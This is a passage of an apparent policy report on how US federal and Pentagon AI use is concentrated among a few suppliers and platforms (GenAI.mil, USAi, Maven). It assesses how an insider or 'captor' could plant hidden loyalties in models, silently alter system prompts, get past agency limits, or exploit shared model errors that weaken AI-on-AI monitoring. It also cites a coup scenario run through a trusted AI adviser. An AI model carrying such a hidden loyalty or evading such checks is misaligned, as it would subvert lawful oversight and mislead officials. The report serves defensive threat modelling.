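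The inventory's largest gap is the armed forces. It leaves out the Pentagon, parts of the intelligence community, national security systems in other agencies and most basic research. Contract records give a rough idea of what is missing. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) collected 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions. The Pentagon accounted for 1,319 of them and for 98.9% of their combined potential value of $91.8 billion. The government had committed only $7.2 billion by then, and the search would miss any contract that buys AI without mentioning it in the description. Even so, the inventory plainly omits most of the AI that could support armed force.

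The 3,600 uses also represent fewer than 3,600 separate systems, because some agencies entered the same tool several times for different offices. In the 2024 inventory, agencies built over 35% of their operating AI on data platforms they already had, or with code or data from another use, according to the CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs.

### From an agency to a cloud host

An agency that uses a language model may depend on several companies. An integrator builds the tool, a model developer trains the model inside it, and a cloud host runs the model on its servers.

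Veterans Affairs, for example, used AI to review possible security incidents in its Cybersecurity Operations Center and named Andesite AI as the supplier. Andesite's tool used Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, through Bedrock, an Amazon service that hosts models from several developers. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* traced this chain and found Claude in other departments too. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, used Claude through software from Palantir, a large data contractor. Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 through a discounted government-wide deal, FedScoop reported. These three departments all relied on Anthropic's models until President Trump ordered agencies to drop the company in February 2026.

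Face recognition at Homeland Security follows the same pattern and is more closely tied to coercion. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register of the suppliers that agencies named for high-impact uses, lists nine Homeland Security entries for the Japanese company NEC. They belong to Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service. ICE has no contract with NEC and uses NEC's technology through the border agency, so anyone checking only ICE's contracts would miss the connection.

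The Justice Department looks even more divided. The Council on Foreign Relations used the department's AI as its example of a fragmented strategy that could hinder the flow of information. Yet parts of the department share a supplier. The firearms bureau, the office that supports federal prosecutors and the Marshals Service all list products from Axon, which makes software for storing and analysing police evidence.

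### How much agencies depend on each company

Nobody outside the government can properly measure how much agencies rely on the same suppliers, and the government may not be able to either. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has a field for the supplier's name but none for the underlying model or the cloud host. It also lets agencies group common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, instead of reporting each one separately. Agencies named a supplier for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, and some of those names don't identify a company, such as the "AI Service Provider" that the FBI listed for several tools.

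Government Executive counted 102 uses of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. Together these make up less than 4% of the inventory, and the Claude figure is surely too low. Claude doesn't appear in Treasury's inventory, though about 100 of the department's engineers had been coding with Anthropic's products. The Copilot figure doesn't show whose model is in use, because Microsoft can sell a tool that runs on another company's model. The Social Security Administration, for instance, lists "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the supplier of two tools that help its staff with policy questions and disability assessments.

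There seems to be no comparable count for OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon or Palantir. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, but he didn't break this down by company. When IT Brew (2026) asked companies about government use, Google replied that it doesn't disclose agencies' data or uses. Microsoft sent a general report on responsible AI, and Amazon pointed to an announcement about data centres.

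Contract totals don't show whose models the government runs, because the largest contractors are mostly integrators. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms with the most contract value. Palantir's chief executive said in March 2026 that its products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Palantir also works with Microsoft to provide OpenAI's models in classified settings, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. The same analysis reports that government contracts brought in about 54% of Palantir's revenue in 2025, but that share measures Palantir's dependence on governments, not the reverse.

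The Pentagon publishes even less about its use, but one of its officials has described its dependence. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, recalled warning Defense Secretary Hegseth that the department was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He was worried that Claude might refuse a task or go down during an operation. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These agreements should give it alternatives, but the eight may not all be independent, since some of them host other companies' models.

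### The effective number of suppliers

If the shares were known, one number could summarise the dependence. Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the effective number of suppliers:

N = 1 / Σ s², where s is each supplier's share

Suppose forty agencies split their business among three suppliers, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squares of the shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so N, the reciprocal of that sum, is about 2.6. The agencies' business is about as dispersed as if it were split equally among 2.6 suppliers.

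The number of separate suppliers can differ greatly from one step of the supply chain to the next. In a hypothetical example, forty agencies have their own contracts but use only five integrators. Those integrators build on models from three developers, and three of the five use the same developer's model. One cloud company hosts two of the three developers' models.

| What is counted | Shares of the forty agencies | Effective number |
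|---|---|---|
| Agency contracts | 40 shares of 2.5% | 40 |
| Integrators | 5 shares of 20% | 5 |
| Model developers | 60%, 20%, 20% | 2.3 |
| Cloud hosts | 80%, 20% | 1.5 |

In this example, a captor has a 30% chance of getting into each of the three suppliers, which serve 50%, 30% and 20% of the agencies. If he needs more than half of the agencies, he must get into the largest supplier and at least one of the others, and his chance is about 15%. It would be well under 1% if he had to attack forty unrelated agencies one at a time, with the same 30% chance at each. But if he needs only a third of the agencies, the largest supplier alone is enough, or the two smaller ones together. His chance is then about 36%, slightly higher than the 30% he would have against a single supplier.

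The usefulness of N depends on how the shares are measured. Measuring them by number of uses gives a tool for booking meetings the same weight as a tool for identifying people at the border, while measuring them by spending gives an expensive pilot more weight than a free chatbot with 50,000 users. To assess the risk of capture, it would be better to calculate N separately for the systems that matter most, such as policing, payments and military command, but the public records don't allow that.

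### Models that make the same mistakes

Even models from different developers aren't fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

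Models from the same company shared more errors, but a common developer explained only part of the overlap. More accurate models shared more errors even when they had different developers and designs. Kim and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The newest models may therefore share more errors than the models in these studies, though this would need to be tested.

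The consequences could be large for people the models misjudge. In a hiring simulation, twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Agencies that screened people with different models might likewise flag many of the same innocent people.

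If an engineer at one developer trained a hidden loyalty into its model, a rival's model wouldn't acquire it just because both models get the same chemistry questions wrong. Shared mistakes matter more for detection, because Forethought's proposal to have rival developers' systems monitor each other depends on one model noticing what another has done wrong. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct. A second supplier may therefore be a weaker check than it seems, especially on mistakes that most models make.

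### What an insider could reach

An engineer at a model developer who wanted to help a plotter would have to alter the model, get it past the company's tests and get the altered version into government use. Routine updates could then help spread it among agencies. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026. One of the models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. ChatGPT Enterprise is authorised by FedRAMP, the government's shared security review for cloud services. A shared review saves agencies from repeating the same work, but anything the reviewers miss can get into every agency that relies on them.

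The damage from a compromised model would depend on what an agency used it for. A writing assistant could leak drafts or slant summaries, but it would have no power to make arrests. The tool at Veterans Affairs was more sensitive because a compromised model could have classified a real intrusion as harmless. If several agencies used the same model to review incidents, all of them might miss the same attack. A compromised coding assistant could write weaknesses into an agency's software that would remain after the agency changed suppliers.

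Insiders at other companies in the chain would have different powers. Someone at an integrator might change what data a tool receives or who may use it, regardless of which developer's model the tool runs on. Someone at a cloud host might interrupt several developers' models at once. Separate contracts with those developers would do little to stop either person.

Separate hosting helps most against changes made to a model after delivery. If agencies use a model on the developer's servers, an insider there could alter it for all of them at once. If each agency runs a fixed copy in its own cloud account, the insider would have to get the change into a new version and wait for the agencies to install it. Separate hosting does not protect against a loyalty hidden in the model before delivery.

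Using different versions of a model can limit that problem. StateChat ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when NASA listed the older Sonnet 3.5 for two of its chatbots. Tampering that began with Sonnet 4.5 would not have affected those two chatbots. Agencies probably shouldn't keep old models just for this reason, since they can be less capable and may have known weaknesses. But if agencies installed updates at different times, the first to update would have a chance to warn the others.

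An agency's settings can limit what a corrupted model can do, even when every agency has the same version. The agency can keep the model away from sensitive records, stop it from sending messages or changing files, and require an official to approve its actions. Homeland Security and a benefits office might rent the same model but set different limits, so an insider who had corrupted it could do far more in one than in the other. These limits work only if the supplier's insider can't change the software that enforces them. If the same integrator sets the permissions for both agencies, an insider there could loosen the limits at both.

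An agency that discovers a compromised supplier can also leave, and some can do so quickly. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that State replaced the Claude model in StateChat with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within about ten days of Trump's order. The change set the chatbot's information back from June 2025 to May 2024. Treasury said its engineers had moved to other coding tools easily, but it wasn't clear whether NASA had an alternative ready for its two chatbots. These agencies were all leaving because of a public order, whereas somebody would first have to find a hidden compromise. The same ease of switching would also let a senior official move thousands of employees to a compromised model without asking them to change tools.

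## Enterprise AI platforms in the Pentagon and civilian agencies

The State Department could drop Claude within about ten days because its staff reached the model through one chatbot, and replacing the model behind it changed it for everyone. An enterprise AI platform likewise allows a model to be replaced in one place for a whole department or government. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, has replaced several tools that the armed services ran separately. Civilian agencies can use USAi, the General Services Administration's (GSA's) shared platform.

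### What passes through a platform

Suppose a Navy logistics officer needs a summary of the rules on lending spare parts to an ally. She logs in to GenAI.mil with her Common Access Card, the identity card that Pentagon staff and contractors carry, and chooses among Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Before the model receives her question, it usually receives standing instructions, called a system prompt. These might set the tone of its answers or rule out certain topics, and she normally doesn't see them.

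Gemini on GenAI.mil can also retrieve documents and search the web, then use what it finds in its answer. If the officer needs the same summary every month, she can build an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out several steps by itself. The platform logs what she does, and someone can suspend her account, one of the models or the whole service.

A captor could interfere at any of these points, but he would need different people's help at each, and some of them could affect far more users than others. On a platform like GenAI.mil, the arrangement is probably close to this:

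| Control point | Who can change it | How many people one change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in | Administrators of the identity system | One employee, or all 3 million |
| Choice of model | The office that runs the platform | Everyone on the platform |
| Standing instructions | The platform's administrators, a model's supplier or an agent's builder | Everyone who uses the platform, that model or that agent |
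| Data connections | The platform's administrators and the office that owns the data | Everyone who may search that data |
| Agents | The employee who built the agent | From one person to several thousand |
| Logs | The system's operators and security staff | Everyone whose activity the platform records |
| Suspension | The platform's office, a model's supplier or the commander of a network | Everyone on the platform, model or network |

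NIPRGPT, an earlier Air Force platform, shows how officials can divide some of these powers. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) explains that the system logged and audited every interaction, and that users agreed to let the government monitor and search what they stored. Air Force technicians ran the system, but the Defense Information Systems Agency, which serves the whole Pentagon, also watched for intrusions. An authorising official separately oversaw its permission to operate. A rogue technician would therefore have had to escape detection by people in another organisation. GenAI.mil may divide these jobs differently.

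Logs can help investigators find tampering, but they could also help a captor, for example by showing which officers had asked whether an order was lawful. NIPRGPT's terms protected privileged communications with lawyers from investigative searches, but that protection works only if the people who hold the logs honor it.

Tampering with standing instructions would be harder for users to notice. A single added sentence could make a model play down certain rules or leave out certain sources, and its answers would still look normal. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that, under federal purchasing guidance, a supplier that didn't develop the model may have to disclose the system prompts and filters it adds. But this guidance covers suppliers, so it wouldn't reveal a sentence that the government's own administrators had added.

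### The services' own tools

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the military's unclassified network. People from every service could use it, and it had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

The Army had its own tools. Its AI Integration Center began developing CamoGPT in 2024 to answer questions from Army doctrine and training materials. In May 2025 the Army added the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, which Ask Sage runs under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. The Workspace started with models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others (U.S. Army, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*), and by January 2026 it offered more than 23 models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that within about a month of the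 launch, the Pentagon's central AI office had given Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the Workspace to combatant commands and key Pentagon offices. Some consolidation had therefore begun before GenAI.mil existed.

On 17 April 2025, the Army used its control over its own networks to block NIPRGPT for everyone on them. Gabriel Chiulli, the chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. He said soldiers had been using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk, and that Air Force guidance on using them might contradict the Army's. He also worried about what would happen when the service was no longer free.

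Chiulli could impose the ban because each military network's commander decides which security risks to accept. Pentagon policy encourages commanders to accept software that another service has approved, but doesn't require it. If someone had compromised NIPRGPT, the Army could have cut it off without asking the Air Force, and the damage would have stopped at the edge of the Army's networks. But the same power lets one official take a useful tool away from a whole service. One veteran campaigner for better Pentagon purchasing called the ban unprecedented.

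### GenAI.mil replaces most of them

GenAI.mil went live on 9 December 2025. A team in the Pentagon's research and engineering office built it, and Gemini was the only model at first, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Staff across the military saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI". People in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether somebody had hacked them. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026), their fears ended when they saw a memo and videos from Defense Secretary Hegseth, who told every member of the department to log in and use AI daily.

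It was sensible for staff to suspect the message, and to stop once the secretary had vouched for it. But staff may stop questioning an unfamiliar program once their leaders order them to use it, so a captor with lawful authority has an easier start than a hacker.

The services adopted GenAI.mil quickly. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that by early February 2026, five of the six branches had made it their main AI platform and the Navy had made it mandatory. The exception was the Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and was still developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its staff could also use GenAI.mil.

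The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, months earlier than planned and three weeks after GenAI.mil's launch. Users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and their uploaded files didn't transfer automatically. The Air Force had given users no tool for exporting their work when DefenseScoop published *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. People who had built routines around NIPRGPT had to rebuild them elsewhere, and the Air Force lost a fallback if GenAI.mil failed.

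The Army gave all its personnel access to GenAI.mil but kept its other tools. It returned CamoGPT to research and development and left the Workspace open for everyday use, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026). If GenAI.mil went down or gave suspicious answers, soldiers would still have another platform, with a different operator and more models. Keeping that platform preserves some of the dispersion that the move to GenAI.mil otherwise removed, though the Pentagon may see it as duplication.

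GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by early February and about 1.7 million by July, a little over half of the Department of War's 3 million military, civilian and contract staff. The department was still reporting 1.7 million on 31 August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure for late September that exceeds the all-time total reported in August. These counts don't measure how much people rely on the platform, since someone who tried it once because of Hegseth's memo counts the same as someone who drafts every report with it.

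The central AI office also moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the platform. The tool had been part of the War Data Platform until 26 June 2026, when the office stopped supporting the old version. The CDAO (2026), as the office was then called, said the move would put the tool where all employees could use it. Staff have more reason to keep using a chatbot when it is also where they look up the rules.

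The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August. For almost nine months before that, the portal had depended on one company's model, Gemini. Pentagon officials had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms prevented it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### USAi and OneGov

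Civilian agencies consolidated less. GSA gave its own staff a chatbot with several companies' models in March 2025, and that August it launched USAi for the rest of the federal government. Agencies could use USAi for free to try out chatbots, write code and summarise documents. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies had joined by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year.

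USAi leaves several control points with the agencies. Each can decide which employees use which models, configure its own settings and run its own tests, according to FedTech (2025). Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said that what agencies put into the tools is completely private to them, and that GSA works with data such as which agencies are adopting AI. Nextgov's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) also reported that GSA was forming a board of participating agencies to advise on the platform. This divides control better than a platform with the same settings for every agency. But GSA operates the system that the agencies' settings run on, so a corrupt administrator there might be able to bypass them.

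Whitman told MeriTalk in May 2026 that USAi gives agencies baseline access to models and isn't meant to be their only source. If agencies only test models on it, losing it would do them little harm. But agencies can also connect their own software to its models, and Whitman has said GSA designed it for operational use. An agency that ran part of its benefits process this way would need GSA to keep the connection working.

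GSA has already used its power to suspend a model. On 27 February 2026 it announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products that agencies can buy on terms GSA has negotiated. GSA presented this as support for President Trump's directive to stop using the company's technology. A federal court in California paused the directive about a month later, on 26 March, and GSA (2026) withdrew the removal. One agency could therefore take a model away from every USAi customer. An agency with its own contract and copy of the model might have had to obey the same directive, but one of its own officials would have had to carry it out.

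Agencies themselves run what they buy through OneGov, the programme behind GSA's government-wide purchasing deals. MeriTalk reported in October 2026 that OneGov's aims include standard contract terms and fewer duplicate purchases. That month, GSA signed a OneGov agreement with US AI, a small Maryland company that has no connection with the USAi platform. The company's product lets agencies build and run their own AI applications with models of their choice.

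GSA also ended Anthropic's OneGov deal in February, which had made Claude available to all three branches of the federal government. But many government users were running Claude in their own organisations, and ending a purchasing deal doesn't switch off those systems. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed among these users the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to plan a drive on Mars.

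A captor inside OneGov could influence what agencies buy next but would not directly control the systems they already run. The captor could still do harm slowly by steering most agencies towards one supplier. Each agency would sign its own order and operate its own system, but an insider at that supplier would gain a route into all of them.

### Three models behind one entrance

The Pentagon described adding Grok as "eliminating vendor lock", where vendor lock means dependence on one supplier. This is partly true, because staff could switch to ChatGPT or Grok the same day if Google withdrew Gemini or somebody compromised it. They can also compare answers. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says users can now get "a first, second and third opinion".

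The extra models give much less protection against the people who run the platform. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a captor has a 30% chance of compromising each model's supplier and a 10% chance of winning over an administrator who can change all the models at once. With one model on the platform, his chance of capturing it is 37%. With three models, if he needs at least two of them, it is about 29%. However many suppliers the Pentagon added, his chance would never fall below 10%, because the administrator could still change every model. If he needs only one of the three, for example to read sensitive drafts, his chance rises to about 69% because he can succeed through any of the suppliers.

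How much GenAI.mil's administrators could change depends on how the platform works. Lopez describes the original site as hosting a link to the Pentagon's version of Gemini. If GenAI.mil is still mostly a front page for three separate products, its administrators control who gets in and which products appear, while the three companies control much of what happens next. Each product does have its own features, including agents in Gemini, custom chatbots in ChatGPT and reusable "playbooks" in Grok. Ask Sage built the Army's Workspace with a software layer between the user and every model, which tags data and checks who may see it. Someone who took over that layer could interfere with all the models at once, so even a platform with more than 23 models may have one very powerful set of administrators.

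GenAI.mil and USAi also differ in who could refuse to use them. Everyone who runs GenAI.mil and nearly everyone who uses it answers to the defense secretary. An Army official may still have the formal power to block outside software, but using that power against a platform that Hegseth has told everyone to use would be much harder than blocking an Air Force experiment. USAi serves agencies with separate heads, who can decline to join and keep their own tools. But those heads answer to the president, so their independence would help far more against a rogue GSA administrator than against the White House.

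### From office assistant to something more

The Pentagon has cleared the three models on GenAI.mil for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Staff use them mostly for paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. Capturing the site today wouldn't give anyone command of military forces, because nobody can use it to launch missiles or deploy troops.

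Someone who captured GenAI.mil could still use it to mislead people. An officer who doubted an order might use it to search policy documents for the limits on deploying troops inside the United States, and a compromised model could give her and thousands of other officers the same slanted summary. Forethought's coup scenario, in which plotters speak to most of an army through its trusted AI adviser, depends on this kind of reach. GenAI.mil has that reach, but there is little sign that officers trust it with such decisions, and they can still read the original documents or call a lawyer.

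The platform would matter more if its agents acted without much supervision. Google's Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing what they want, became available on GenAI.mil in March 2026. By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Most were probably little used, since together they had about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. Some of the most popular ones draft routine staff documents, which a person is supposed to review. But a popular agent can have thousands of users in a week, and if its builder can edit it after sharing it, a junior employee could influence as many people as a senior administrator.

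Other uses are closer to security. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to build an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This saves overworked staff time, but they may also spend less time looking at the details, where they might notice something wrong. The Pentagon is also testing agents that do parts of the paperwork for approving new software, which Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, cites as a way to approve software faster. If a compromised model prepared the evidence that an authorising official relies on, it could help other compromised software get onto military networks.

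Moving GenAI.mil to classified networks would bring it closer to operations. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the central AI office, said in spring 2026 that the Pentagon planned to take the platform to Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified work, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Edwards reported in July that the platform already hosted several companies' products at those levels. But the same article quotes the office's chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that "we're looking at GenAI.mil going to higher classification levels", so Edwards seems to have confused the platform with the separate agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced in May.

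Links to operational data would probably matter most. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reported that the central office's data work covered 800 sources by October 2026 and that the Pentagon had designed GenAI.mil to bring models to existing data. The task force already builds tools that combine GenAI.mil with the War Data Platform and Maven, a military data and targeting system.

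Even well-protected records can reveal more when a model reads them together. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at an AI conference in November. A military organisation gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness reports and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days, and the model produces a list of weak points that none of the records contained. A plotter would want that list to decide which units he could ignore, and he could get it by asking one question from an authorised account.

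## Joining the armed services' command networks

Commanders direct their forces through networks separate from GenAI.mil. Since 2019, the Pentagon has been trying to connect these networks across the armed services and with allies, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2).

For decades, the Pentagon bought ships, aircraft and radars mainly for how well each worked alone, and contractors' proprietary designs made them hard to connect. *Defense Command and Control*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office published for Congress in April 2025, describes the effect on an operations centre, where an analyst turns between screens showing data from several systems and types the important parts into yet another system. This "swivel chair" analysis is slow, and AI tools can't sort data that stays in separate places. But it puts a person between the systems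 who may notice a report that makes no sense.

CJADC2 is a set of goals meant to guide what the whole military buys, not a machine or a single contract. The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", which a senior Air Force official told GAO is now widely seen as unrealistic. In October 2024 the team coordinating CJADC2 settled on 12 functions instead, such as tracking targets over time, suggesting courses of action and passing orders to subordinate commanders.

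### One target, from sensor to weapon

Suppose a Navy ship's radar picks up a vehicle on an enemy coast, and the nearest weapon that can hit it belongs to an Army rocket battery. Stars and Stripes (2025) used a similar case to explain CJADC2. The radar reports the contact automatically. If the Army's software can't read the Navy's format, a gateway translates the report and forwards it without anyone retyping it. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) claims in one passage that new Army technology has cut the time from sensor to weapon from minutes to milliseconds, and in another that it has cut it to seconds, either of which leaves a person little time to think.

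The Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform that Palantir developed, can then analyze the radar contact by combining it with drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports. Image-recognition software might label the vehicle a missile launcher. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, people can check such labels in Maven. Some intelligence may reach commanders without this check. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026.

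Software can then suggest responses, including a strike by the rocket battery. The commander, or an officer the commander has delegated the decision to, chooses and approves the strike. The battery's crew receives the order and fires. Software has done most of the searching and comparing, while people have checked the label, approved the attack and fired the weapon. The analyst could have stopped a mistaken strike and the crew could have refused an unlawful one, but only the commander's approval authorised the use of force.

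### Separate programmes and a shared platform

Each military department has its own programme for connecting its forces. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control puts data from many sources into a shared layer that every level of a division can use, and the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have been testing it. The Navy's Project Overmatch builds communications for widely dispersed ships, including in places where an enemy is trying to disrupt those communications. The Air Force's battle network connects Air Force and Space Force programmes so that commanders can direct operations from many locations. It includes the Advanced Battle Management System, which GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) describes as a secure network for sharing data from the field.

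The combatant commands, which run operations, have added their own systems. GAO listed examples from eight of the 11 commands, including Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, which gives planners a shared picture of targets.

In February 2024 the Pentagon said it had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the department still had no framework to guide its CJADC2 investments or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands couldn't explain how their projects fitted into it.

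GAO also found barriers that better software alone wouldn't remove. Officials often classify data in ways that keep it on certain networks, and a military department that can classify data doesn't necessarily have authority to move it between classification levels. Intelligence agencies have their own standards and often don't share their data with the wider department. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that solving such problems was beyond their purview. GAO recommended a framework, a way to share lessons from experiments and a plan for dealing with the barriers. GAO's web page about the audit lists all three recommendations as open.

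GAO meant this as criticism, but the same barriers would obstruct a plotter. They have weakened since the audit, largely because of Maven.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in surveillance footage. Palantir's 2024 contract for Maven was worth up to $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton, 2026). Every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts since 1 October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*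 (Terrill, 2026).

The Army's network isn't fully separate from Maven either. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* notes that the Army network's data layer also includes Palantir software. An insider at Palantir might therefore have a route into both.

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status would give Maven a separate budget line and make it about as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reported that the memo also moved Maven's administration and security approval from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's research and engineering organisation. That organisation already oversaw GenAI.mil and the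 War Data Platform, so one under secretary, Emil Michael, would oversee all three.

Harper repeated Feinberg's deadline eight days before it expired but didn't report that the department had met it. In August, a Pentagon official wouldn't say whether every combatant command could use Maven's latest technology, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). Maven has spread widely, but it is less clear how far it has connected the commands' other systems.

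The War Data Platform brings together data for AI tools across the Department of War. It grew out of Advana, which the Pentagon's comptroller started in 2019 to reconcile incompatible databases for an audit, as Breaking Defense explained. The department split Advana into three parts in *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) and made the War Data Platform responsible for providing standard access to data.

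Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), made it harder to withhold that data. Military departments and other components had 30 days to give the central AI office catalogues of their data, including how to access it. The office can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Anyone who refuses its request must explain why to Michael within seven days, and he can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't in statute.

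The data can stay where it is, since the strategy asks for linked catalogues rather than one database, and officials had told GAO that the department wouldn't have a single repository. But an Army office that keeps its own database no longer has the final say over who can use it. MeriTalk reported that Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the central AI office, told a Google conference in October that "the expectation from the top is that you are going to share your data".

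The Pentagon and the military departments still run several systems for managing identities and log-ins, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*, published in December 2026. About 15 common-use networks had not yet joined DODNet, the Pentagon's centrally managed network. During the fiscal year that began in October, all 11 combatant commands should start moving to a shared environment that uses DODNet's infrastructure. The Air Force has handed the Defense Information Systems Agency the main effort to share data with allies, MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares for MPE Rollout in Pacific, European Theaters* reported.

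### Data, advice and command

Officers on a joined network may share data, so that they all see the same ships and units. They may share advice, if they use the same software to rank targets or plans. They may also share a commander who can give all of them orders. A captor who gains control of one of these doesn't automatically gain control of the others.

CJADC2 has mainly joined data and advice. It hasn't changed the chain of command, which under federal law runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. A Marine with a Maven account may see much more than before, but the account doesn't give her authority to order an Army battery to fire.

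Some of the 12 functions do involve command, including distributing orders and managing authorities such as rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. Sending orders through a shared system doesn't change who may lawfully give them, though it could make unlawful orders easier to send. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that sharing information and exercising command were "two fundamentally different things", but he thought Maven's permanent status could, in theory, move it from one towards the other.

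Even with incompatible equipment, the services never had fully separate command. They mainly supply forces to the combatant commands, and each combatant commander already directs people from several services. An admiral in charge of a combatant command can give orders to the Army units under him even if their computers can't exchange data with the Navy's. Incompatibility would slow him down and make him depend on more people, but he would keep his authority. The more important divisions in command are between the combatant commands, whose commanders all answer to the defense secretary.

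### A faction that uses the shared picture

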